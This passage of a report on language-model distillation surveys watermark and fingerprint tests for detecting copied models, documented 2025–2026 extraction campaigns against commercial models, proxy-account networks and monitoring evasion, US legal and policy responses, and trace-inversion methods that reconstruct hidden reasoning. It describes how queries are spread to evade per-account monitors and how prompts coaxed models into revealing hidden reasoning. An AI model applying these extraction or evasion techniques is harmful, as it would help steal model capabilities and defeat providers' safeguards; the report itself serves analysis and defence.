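The older test does badly in the last row because exact sequences of three tokens recur less often. The new test compares whole collections of answers. Chang and colleagues calculate how training on the suspect's answers would change the weights of a small reference model. They repeat this for new answers that the target generates under the real key and under 999 decoy keys, and subtract the changes that text from unrelated models would also cause. They then rank the 1,000 keys by how closely the remaining changes match the suspect's. If the suspect was not trained on the target's answers, the real key would rank first only about once in 1,000 tests.

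The new test is unreliable when few of the copy's training examples are watermarked. With the watermark based on three tokens and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it did no better than chance when at most 10% of the examples were watermarked, but caught more than 90% of copies when at least 75% were. The owner also has to guess what kind of task the copy was trained on. In another experiment with the same watermark and false-alarm rate, the test caught 83% of copies trained on mathematics problems when it used similar questions, but 10% when it used simpler school problems and 4% when it used programming questions.

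Later training can also hide the pattern. After further fine-tuning on general reasoning text, the test caught only 1% of copies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even with the easiest watermark. A different test still caught 82%, but it requires the suspect model's weights and training text, which an owner could probably get only through a court. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, also cite work showing that later training can often weaken or remove such watermarks.

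### Planting an association in reasoning traces

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to rewrite 10% of the target's reasoning traces to include a secret association between a trigger and a response. A copy trained on the traces learns the association, and the owner checks for it by sending the suspected copy questions with the trigger. This watermark doesn't depend on word statistics. The researchers also used rewriting to make traces less useful for training.

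They compared their watermark with four others on school mathematics problems. The target model's accuracy was 88.8% without a watermark. The last three columns show first how often 20 questions revealed the watermark in a copy, then how often they produced a false alarm with a model not trained on watermarked text.

| Watermark | Target's accuracy | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion |
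|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 88.8% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| Hidden wave in the word probabilities | 69.0% | 6% / 16% | 4% / 13% | 8% / 7% |
| Green list | 71.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 88% / 0% |
| Inserted messages | 88.8% | 100% / 2% | 52% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Rewritten traces | 91.0% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The synonym watermark was useless as evidence because its test flagged nearly every model as a copy. Of the other methods, inserting messages performed closest to rewriting, but rewriting needed fewer questions. With five questions instead of 20, rewriting still revealed the watermark at least 98% of the time in two of the copies, but only 55% of the time in the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

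These rates come from 100 random draws of questions, so they don't show how often the test would wrongly flag models from many different developers. The copies also learned from a single target. Mixing in text from other sources would dilute the association, and the experiment did not measure how much dilution would make the test fail.

Ma and colleagues tried separately to remove the watermark by filtering the traces, by paraphrasing them, and by using CDG-KD, a method that Yi and colleagues designed in 2025 to scrub statistical watermarks during distillation. The watermark remained detectable each time, and the copies became worse at mathematics. CDG-KD works by finding shifts in word choice, whereas this watermark shows only when the trigger appears. The simulated copiers did not know the secret text, so the result applies only to copiers who don't know it.

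*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) improved the statistical approach. Its method uses a stand-in for the copy to choose the words that would make the watermark easiest to detect after training. For the same loss of quality, it gave stronger evidence of copying than earlier methods in mathematics, dialogue and programming.

### Signatures in the logits

A language model's probabilities also carry a mark that the owner doesn't have to add. In the five-token model used earlier to explain the attack on the last layer, the logit of token 3 always equals the sum of the logits of tokens 1 and 2. The last layer forces this relation on every output, and a model with a different last layer would have different relations.

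In 2025 Finlayson and colleagues used a tighter constraint. Many language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, which puts every hidden state on a sphere. The last layer stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. In the five-token model, rescaling would keep the sum of the squares of the first two logits constant. An output that lies on a particular model's ellipsoid almost certainly came from that model. Finlayson and colleagues argue that forging such an output without the parameters is infeasible in practice, because calculating a large commercial model's ellipsoid from its outputs would take too much work.

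This signature could expose a company that secretly resold another model's answers or ran stolen weights, if its service returned probabilities. It doesn't reveal imitation, because a copy trained on the target's text has its own last layer and therefore its own ellipsoid.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If the owner added no watermark, an investigator can test whether the suspect finds the target's text unusually easy to predict. Predictability alone is misleading, because some models write text that every other model predicts well. Rawat and colleagues therefore measured how much the suspect had improved on a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. For each possible source they calculated

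score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the suspect,

where the loss is the average negative log probability of the source's text. Suppose the loss on source A's text fell from 1.5 to 0.9, while the loss on source B's fell from 1.0 to 0.8. The suspect still predicts B's text better, but A has the higher score (0.6 against 0.2) and is the more likely teacher.

This method picked the right source for all 19 copies that Rawat and colleagues had trained themselves. It also picked DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. When the method used R1's final answers without its reasoning traces, it was wrong for all seven. This seriously limits the method for owners who hide their models' reasoning traces, although they could presumably run it on the hidden traces themselves.

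Deciding whether a model had learned from any of the candidates was harder than picking the most likely one. Accuracy was 83% when the researchers had calibrated the test on other copies of the same source and 61% when the source was new, compared with 50% for guessing. The method ranked R1 first among the candidate sources for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Rawat and colleagues call such findings preliminary because real models may learn from several sources and the candidates may have learned from each other.

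Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, calibrated a similar test by training some models on the target's reasoning and others only on reference answers. The test detected every copy at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but the study was small and used only one target.

### Names, style and shared phrases

Public accusations often start with weaker evidence, such as a model naming another company's product when a user asks who made it. Lee and colleagues used this "identity leakage" in 2025 as one measure of distillation, along with the similarity of models' responses. Unusual characters can also be a clue. Rawat and colleagues found that copies of OpenAI's o1 had inherited its tendency to use them, but three of Google's Gemma models, which the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1, showed a smaller version of the same effect.

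In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) looked for similarities between hidden reasoning traces they had recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 and the output of several open models, including Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.2, from Z.ai. They started a model's reasoning with the first few words of Claude's and let the model continue on its own.

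Starting Kimi K3 with Claude's words changed the style of its final answers on 30 difficult exam questions. A score for the overlap in words and phrases between its answers and Claude's rose from 0.16 to 0.31 on science and mathematics questions and from 0.20 to 0.29 on the others. The same treatment barely affected Inkling, a model from the US company Thinking Machines. Starting Kimi K3 with Inkling's words, or Inkling with Kimi K3's, had no significant effect either.

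The reasoning changed less. On another 90 problems, the researchers trained a classifier to tell each model's reasoning from Claude's, with a score of 1.0 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning guessing. When the reasoning began with four of Claude's words, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.94 for GLM-5.2 and from 0.99 to 0.97 for Kimi K3, so the classifier could still separate them easily. Both models did start using some of Claude's characteristic phrases, such as "let me think about", which had not been among their own most distinctive phrases. Part of the shift toward Claude was a general reaction to unfamiliar openings, because opening words from the older Kimi K2.5 also made both models sound slightly more like Claude.

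Panfilov and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised Claude's reasoning. Kimi K3, the model most likely to reproduce it, would have needed about 10 billion attempts to write a typical 16-token stretch word for word. But on ten competition problems, after writing its own reasoning, Kimi K3 could reproduce 16 tokens of a final answer by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in as few as 100 attempts. No other model could do so within 100 million attempts. This is hard to explain by a shared way of writing mathematics, but ten problems are a small sample.

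The researchers state that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". They had few traces, recovered them by an imperfect method, and could not control how other companies ran the open models.

Even clear evidence that a model learned from Claude's or ChatGPT's text could have an innocent explanation. The text may have reached the model through public web pages, as DeepSeek says OpenAI's answers reached R1's base model. A developer can also train on a public dataset without knowing which model wrote it, or on the output of another model that had learned from Claude or ChatGPT.

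A text watermark can show that a model learned from text generated by a provider's API, but not that the model's developer queried the API or broke its terms. The watermark survives when someone posts the text, so the developer could have collected it from there. To show that the developer queried the API or broke its terms, the provider needs other evidence, such as account records that connect the queries to the developer.

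## Reported campaigns against commercial language models, 2025 and 2026

Most public accusations that one company copied another's language model are based on account records. These records can show who sent the queries and what the senders asked for, but not what happened to the answers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government have reported such campaigns since January 2025, and every company they have named is Chinese. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there who want Claude's answers must hide who they are or get the answers from someone else.

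### The first accusations

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models, and DeepSeek had put the cost of training its base model, V3, at only about $5.6 million. Later that month, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but did not publish any. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a similar accusation on television. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites Sacks's accusation as an early case.

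In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and had systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, and Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not name a culprit, but it attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. It said it had seen no direct attacks on its models by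 the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

### Anthropic's February disclosure

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

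MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot also sought data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. It also asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. Reinforcement learning can use such grades to reinforce a model's own higher-graded answers, without giving it Claude's answers to imitate. Some of what companies call distillation therefore goes beyond the imitation that researchers had tested on classifiers and translation systems.

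Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

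### The White House and Kimi K3

In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", PC Gamer reported. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander". In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack Anthropic knew of. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) took this as a sign that distillation would be very hard to stop.

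The dispute intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest publicly downloadable model. About a week later, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). Fable was Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

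Moonshot denied the allegation and told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

### The joint advisory and its dates

The broadest accusation came from the NSA, CISA and FBI, which published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* in September 2026. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of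 these companies' development strategy.

The section on DeepSeek contains dates that cannot all be right. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. The table compares those dates with the public release dates of ten of the twelve models.

| Model listed as a source | Public release | Before R1? | Before July 2025? |
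|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

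The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match any OpenAI product names. They probably refer to small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025, although the first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024.

So only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one smaller model could have contributed to the original R1. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, and models released that spring could have contributed to the updates. But Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were not yet on sale by mid-2025. The agencies most likely combined evidence from a longer period and gave the wrong end date. That would not clear DeepSeek, but it makes the advisory a poor guide to which DeepSeek models learned from which American ones.

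The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. Moonshot could have trained on that model's answers without opening an account with OpenAI, so its presence on the list is weak evidence of unauthorised access.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its V3 report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was not an estimate of what it would cost to develop such a model from scratch.

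### Anthropic's second report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported much larger numbers and accused seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's campaign was the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic says Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models.

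Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, collected Claude's reasoning through 273 fraudulent accounts and sent it back to Claude for cleaning. This cleaning made up most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu. Zhipu also tried to obtain Fable's cybersecurity skills before releasing GLM-5.3. Anthropic says the company gave up because of Fable's safeguards and turned to another American developer's best model, using the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers.

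Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations and programming sessions to Claude. It had offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, and most of the queries to Claude began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to collect realistic requests.

### OpenAI's account of July

On 30 September, OpenAI described another campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The earliest activity was in the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests intended to extract the models' hidden reasoning. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, related activity involved more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI had stopped it by 28 July. The operators tried to get the models to reveal the reasoning and did not break OpenAI's encryption.

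OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether one actor was behind the whole campaign. Tom's Hardware noted in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that the company did not say how many requests succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

In November OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. It said DeepSeek and people linked to Moonshot were behind some of the attempts to copy its models' internal reasoning, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

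### How the queries reach the model

Many of these campaigns used proxy networks, which Anthropic and the US agencies also call "transfer stations". A reseller opens many accounts, often under false identities or with stolen payment details, and sells access to them. Each customer's request passes through one of these accounts, so the model's provider sees the account but not the customer. If the provider bans one account, the reseller uses another. One network that Anthropic found in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests.

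Spreading the work this way keeps each account's share small. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day on average. OpenAI's 16,000 requests came to about four per user. Even at Alibaba's peak, 3 million exchanges spread over 3,500 accounts would be about 860 each, which is a lot for one person but not for a business that has built Claude into its software. PRADA and the other early monitors analyzed each account separately, so they would have had little evidence of an attack.

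Some developers also used their own customers as a source of queries. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some requests meant for their models to Claude and returned Claude's answers to the users. Both companies kept exchanges for training, and DeepSeek selected requests that came from certain programming tools. This gave them a large supply of inputs from the real task, which attackers on image classifiers had struggled to find. The forwarding also exposed customers' data, including working passwords for a Russian government database and camera footage that a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military was using to track an individual.

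Developers can also buy transcripts from resellers, some of which save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on transcripts from such resellers. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offers access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A developer that buys transcripts sends the provider no queries to collect them, so the provider has no request from that developer to block.

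### The reported campaigns compared

A dash means that the cited source gives no figure.

| Accused | Reported by | Period | Volume | Capability sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | OpenAI, as told by Just Security | – | – | General training material |
| No one named | Google Threat Intelligence Group | 2025 | Over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning in languages other than English |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 2026 | – | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, avoiding censored topics |
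| Moonshot | Anthropic, February 2026 | – | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Tool use, programming, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February 2026 | – | Over 13 million exchanges | Programming, tool use |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 exchanges | Programming, conversation, grading |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September 2026 | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
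| Moonshot | Anthropic, September 2026 | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | Anthropic, September 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Reasoning |
| People associated with Moonshot, and others | OpenAI, September 2026 | 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 requests | Hidden reasoning |

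These volumes do not measure how much training data each company obtained. Some exchanges were for grading or cleaning, some extraction attempts failed, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work. Resellers further complicate the count, because some accounts in one pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### How strong the evidence is

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from companies that say they are victims. They have described the kinds of records they hold, but outsiders cannot check those records. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it named people associated with Moonshot.

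The companies also stand to gain from the accusations. Chinese developers offer cheaper competing models, and Anthropic argued in February that its findings strengthened the case for export controls on chips, which it had long supported. These interests are a reason to want independent confirmation, though they don't make the accusations false. The three agencies' joint advisory is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies did not publish the evidence behind their claims.

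The evidence that the accused companies sent the queries is usually more direct than the evidence of what they did with the answers. Requests traced to named researchers, or traffic that shifted within a day of a new release, are fairly specific evidence of who sent the queries. In some cases Anthropic may have had unusually good evidence about training, because the accused companies used Claude for their own development work. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor its training runs.

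The claim by Kratsios and the three agencies that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers is harder to assess. Anthropic, which made Fable, did not confirm it in its September report, its most detailed on the subject. In that report, Anthropic described attempts on Fable by Zhipu and said that the great majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded in one ten-day period went to Opus. A few requests to Fable would be consistent with that account, and the government may have had other information.

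In independent research, Panfilov and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from several companies' models, and OpenAI acknowledged the weaknesses. These findings make the reported method credible, but neither they nor the researchers' comparison of Claude's text with Kimi K3's establishes who used it.

### How much distillation explains

The three agencies treat distillation as the main reason that Chinese models have come close to American ones. Anthropic made a somewhat weaker claim in February, when it said that the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic published a measurement of distillation's effect. The most direct test would be to train the same base model with and without the disputed answers, but only the accused companies could do that with their own models.

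The imitation experiments of 2023 and 2025 suggest that how much a model gains from training on another model's answers depends on the skill and on whether the answers include reasoning traces. The number of exchanges is therefore a weak guide to what a developer gained. OpenAI's 16,000 requests could have mattered if many of them succeeded. Much of Alibaba's 151 million may have added little. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

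Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would soon affect some Chinese developers' intermediate releases, because they use other models' answers in post-training, the stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. He said limits on computing power would do more to delay their flagship models, which need large pretraining runs. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. If so, access to American models cannot replace most of the computing that Moonshot needs.

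This casts doubt on the agencies' description of distillation as the core of these companies' work. It does not refute Anthropic's claim, because a company can depend on both, and Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios has also suggested that the abilities of distilled models may not last as providers get better at stopping the practice.

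DeepSeek says it picked up answers by OpenAI's models from public web pages. Those answers could explain some similarity between R1 and OpenAI's models, but not the millions of direct exchanges that Anthropic later reported.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics also point out that American developers built their models on other people's work. Media organisations, artists and other creators have sued these developers for training on that work without permission or payment (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books.

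American companies also train models on the output of Chinese ones. Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the post-training of Inkling, a model it released in July 2026. According to Asia Times, critics say this is the same practice that the US government has threatened to punish.

Thinking Machines used the same technique, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 for others to download, and Thinking Machines disclosed that it had used the model. Anthropic complains of false identities, stolen payment details and use that it had forbidden. The lawsuits over training data are a closer parallel to Anthropic's complaint, because those creators did not agree to the use of their work either. This comparison does not disprove the accusations against Chinese companies, but it weakens any argument that training on someone else's output is wrong in itself. It also puts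 American developers in an awkward position if they rely on copyright law.

### What existing law covers

Providers' terms of service forbid unauthorised distillation, and Google warns that violations may lead to legal action. A breach of contract claim is strongest against a customer the provider can identify and bring to court. It is much weaker against a foreign developer that used a reseller's accounts, and weaker still against one that bought transcripts and never agreed to the terms.

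Other areas of US law fit the problem imperfectly:

- **Copyright.** In 2025 a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work must have a human author, so text that a model wrote on its own probably has no copyright. OpenAI's terms have also given customers whatever rights exist in the answers they receive.
- **Trade secrets.** The Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids obtaining a secret through misrepresentation but allows reverse engineering. Answers sold to the public are hard to call secret. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because the provider tries to protect it.
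- **Computer misuse.** In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by using information they are allowed to obtain for an improper purpose. A paying customer who trains a copy may therefore not be breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Someone who opens accounts under false names after a ban is in a weaker position.

According to *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, it is also difficult to prosecute people abroad and to prove that particular answers gave a competing model its abilities. That proof would have to come from watermarks and the other tests for copying.

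### Bills in Congress and threatened sanctions

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would rely on sanctions instead of lawsuits. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 a week later. The Secretary of State would assess which foreign entities are extracting the capabilities of closed American models and publish a list of attackers, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). Listed entities could face sanctions that block their property and could be added to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that implementing the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031.

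何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports that experts object to the bill's heavy reliance on violations of companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. A narrower definition would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. The experts also worry that the government could put a company on the public list based on an AI developer's accusations, without independently verified evidence, and they want it to publish a summary of the evidence in each case. The mistaken dates in the joint advisory show why such a summary would be useful.

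The bill had not become law by mid-November. 虎嗅网 reported in July that the House had passed it, but later that month 何 mentioned only the committee's approval. On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. If the bill has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

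Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides announced a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October. The bill would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Harrigan told Johnson that competitors could stay six to 12 months behind American companies for 5% to 10% of the cost. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the legitimate sharing that open models depend on. The agency's existing glossary entry for model extraction would help little because it fits imitation poorly.

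The executive branch could put companies on the Entity List without waiting for either bill. The US government threatened sanctions over distillation in July, and China responded with a warning (China Daily, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026). By 15 October, the US government had not added any company to the list for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). A month later, Hansen was still calling for it to do so.

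The government has instead tightened access to computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Some operators already providing these services must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule applies whether or not anyone has accused the operators' customers of distillation.

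## Hiding a model's reasoning from its users, 2024 to 2026

Several of the campaigns against commercial language models sought reasoning traces, which R1 and s1 had shown to be very useful for training a copy. OpenAI has withheld its models' traces since September 2024. Anthropic and Google now do the same, giving customers the final answer and a summary of the reasoning. Tests published in 2026 gave conflicting results on how much this protects a model, partly because they measured different things.

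### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024 and explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) why users would see only a summary of its reasoning. The company wanted to be able to read the full version for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. That works only if the model writes its reasoning freely, so OpenAI decided not to train the reasoning to follow content policies or to please users. But unfiltered reasoning may contain things that OpenAI doesn't want users to see.

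Monitoring alone would not require hiding the traces, since customers could read them too. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and tried to offset some of them by training o1 to include any useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers.

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison (2024) took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train on the reasoning. Willison objected to the policy on the day of the release because developers could no longer see the most important part of how the model had handled a complicated prompt. Customers paid the same rate for hidden tokens as for visible ones, and OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 hidden tokens for prompts that needed a lot of reasoning.

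The objection became more serious as companies began to let models work alone on long tasks. O'Shei (2026) concedes in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that a model's written reasoning isn't always reliable, but argues that it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Someone who can read it may be able to stop the process before it deletes or damages something. OpenAI made the same argument for monitoring o1, but O'Shei wants customers to be able to do the monitoring.

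### How much the exact traces add

OpenAI tested the value of the hidden text in an internal study, published on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The company was particularly concerned about cybersecurity. Its models help customers write and defend software, and a copy trained on that harmless work might learn skills that are also useful for attacks.

Two student models, both starting from the same pretrained model, underwent supervised fine-tuning on the same teacher model's work on programming and defensive security. One student's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other's included only what a customer normally sees (the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's interactions with software tools). The student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests.

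OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO reports that the student trained on the exact traces stayed ahead only at the highest amount of computation tested, and that the other student did better when both had less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* explains that this is the computation a student may use while answering, but says only that the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets". This may be because the exact traces taught the student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough computation to finish.

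OpenAI concluded that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The result supports this conclusion for attackers who can afford a lot of computation, and someone looking for serious software vulnerabilities would probably pay for it. The result doesn't support the conclusion for attackers who want a copy that is cheap to run. The study measured how much the exact reasoning traces add to the visible output, so it doesn't show how much a student model can learn from the visible output alone.

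### Reconstructing traces from answers and summaries

An attacker who can't see a trace may be able to produce a substitute that leads to the same answer. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, call this trace inversion. It has three stages:

1. Collect questions, full traces and answers from a model that shows its reasoning, and summarise each trace. Then train another model, the inversion model, to write the full trace when given the question, the summary and the answer.
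2. Send questions to the target, and use the inversion model to write a trace for each of its answers.
3. Train the copy on these synthetic traces and the target's answers.

The synthetic traces only have to be good examples of how to get from the question to the answer, even if they differ from the target's real traces.

The main experiment targeted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and collecting 10,000 of its answers and summaries cost $173.28. Zhang and colleagues trained one inversion model on traces from R1, which is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and another on traces from R1's much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter copy. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy of two students, first Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tests were MATH-500, JEEBench (exam problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

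| Student trained on | MATH-500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 / 42.1 | 28.3 / 16.6 | 28.9 / 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 / 13.0 | 27.6 / 6.3 | 0.8 / 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 / 16.4 | 1.6 / 5.5 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| The small R1 copy's own traces | 63.2 / 48.8 | 19.7 / 11.3 | 22.9 / 9.1 |
| Synthetic traces, inversion model trained on the small R1 copy | 73.2 / 48.3 | 31.6 / 16.8 | 25.6 / 10.2 |
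| R1's own traces | 72.2 / 59.6 | 43.7 / 23.8 | 33.2 / 9.8 |
| Synthetic traces, inversion model trained on R1 | 76.0 / 52.4 | 43.7 / 19.9 | 28.9 / 10.0 |
| Synthetic traces made without summaries, inversion model trained on R1 | 71.8 / 47.2 | 41.6 / 16.6 | 27.7 / 9.7 |

Training on synthetic traces raised Llama's score on MATH-500 from 42.1% to 52.4%, a gain of 10.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues instead emphasise the gap between 52.4% and the 16.4% Llama scored after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because training on the answers and summaries made Llama much worse than it had been before any training. Qwen gained 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 15.4 on JEEBench. Neither student improved at programming, perhaps because the synthetic traces read like solutions to mathematics problems.

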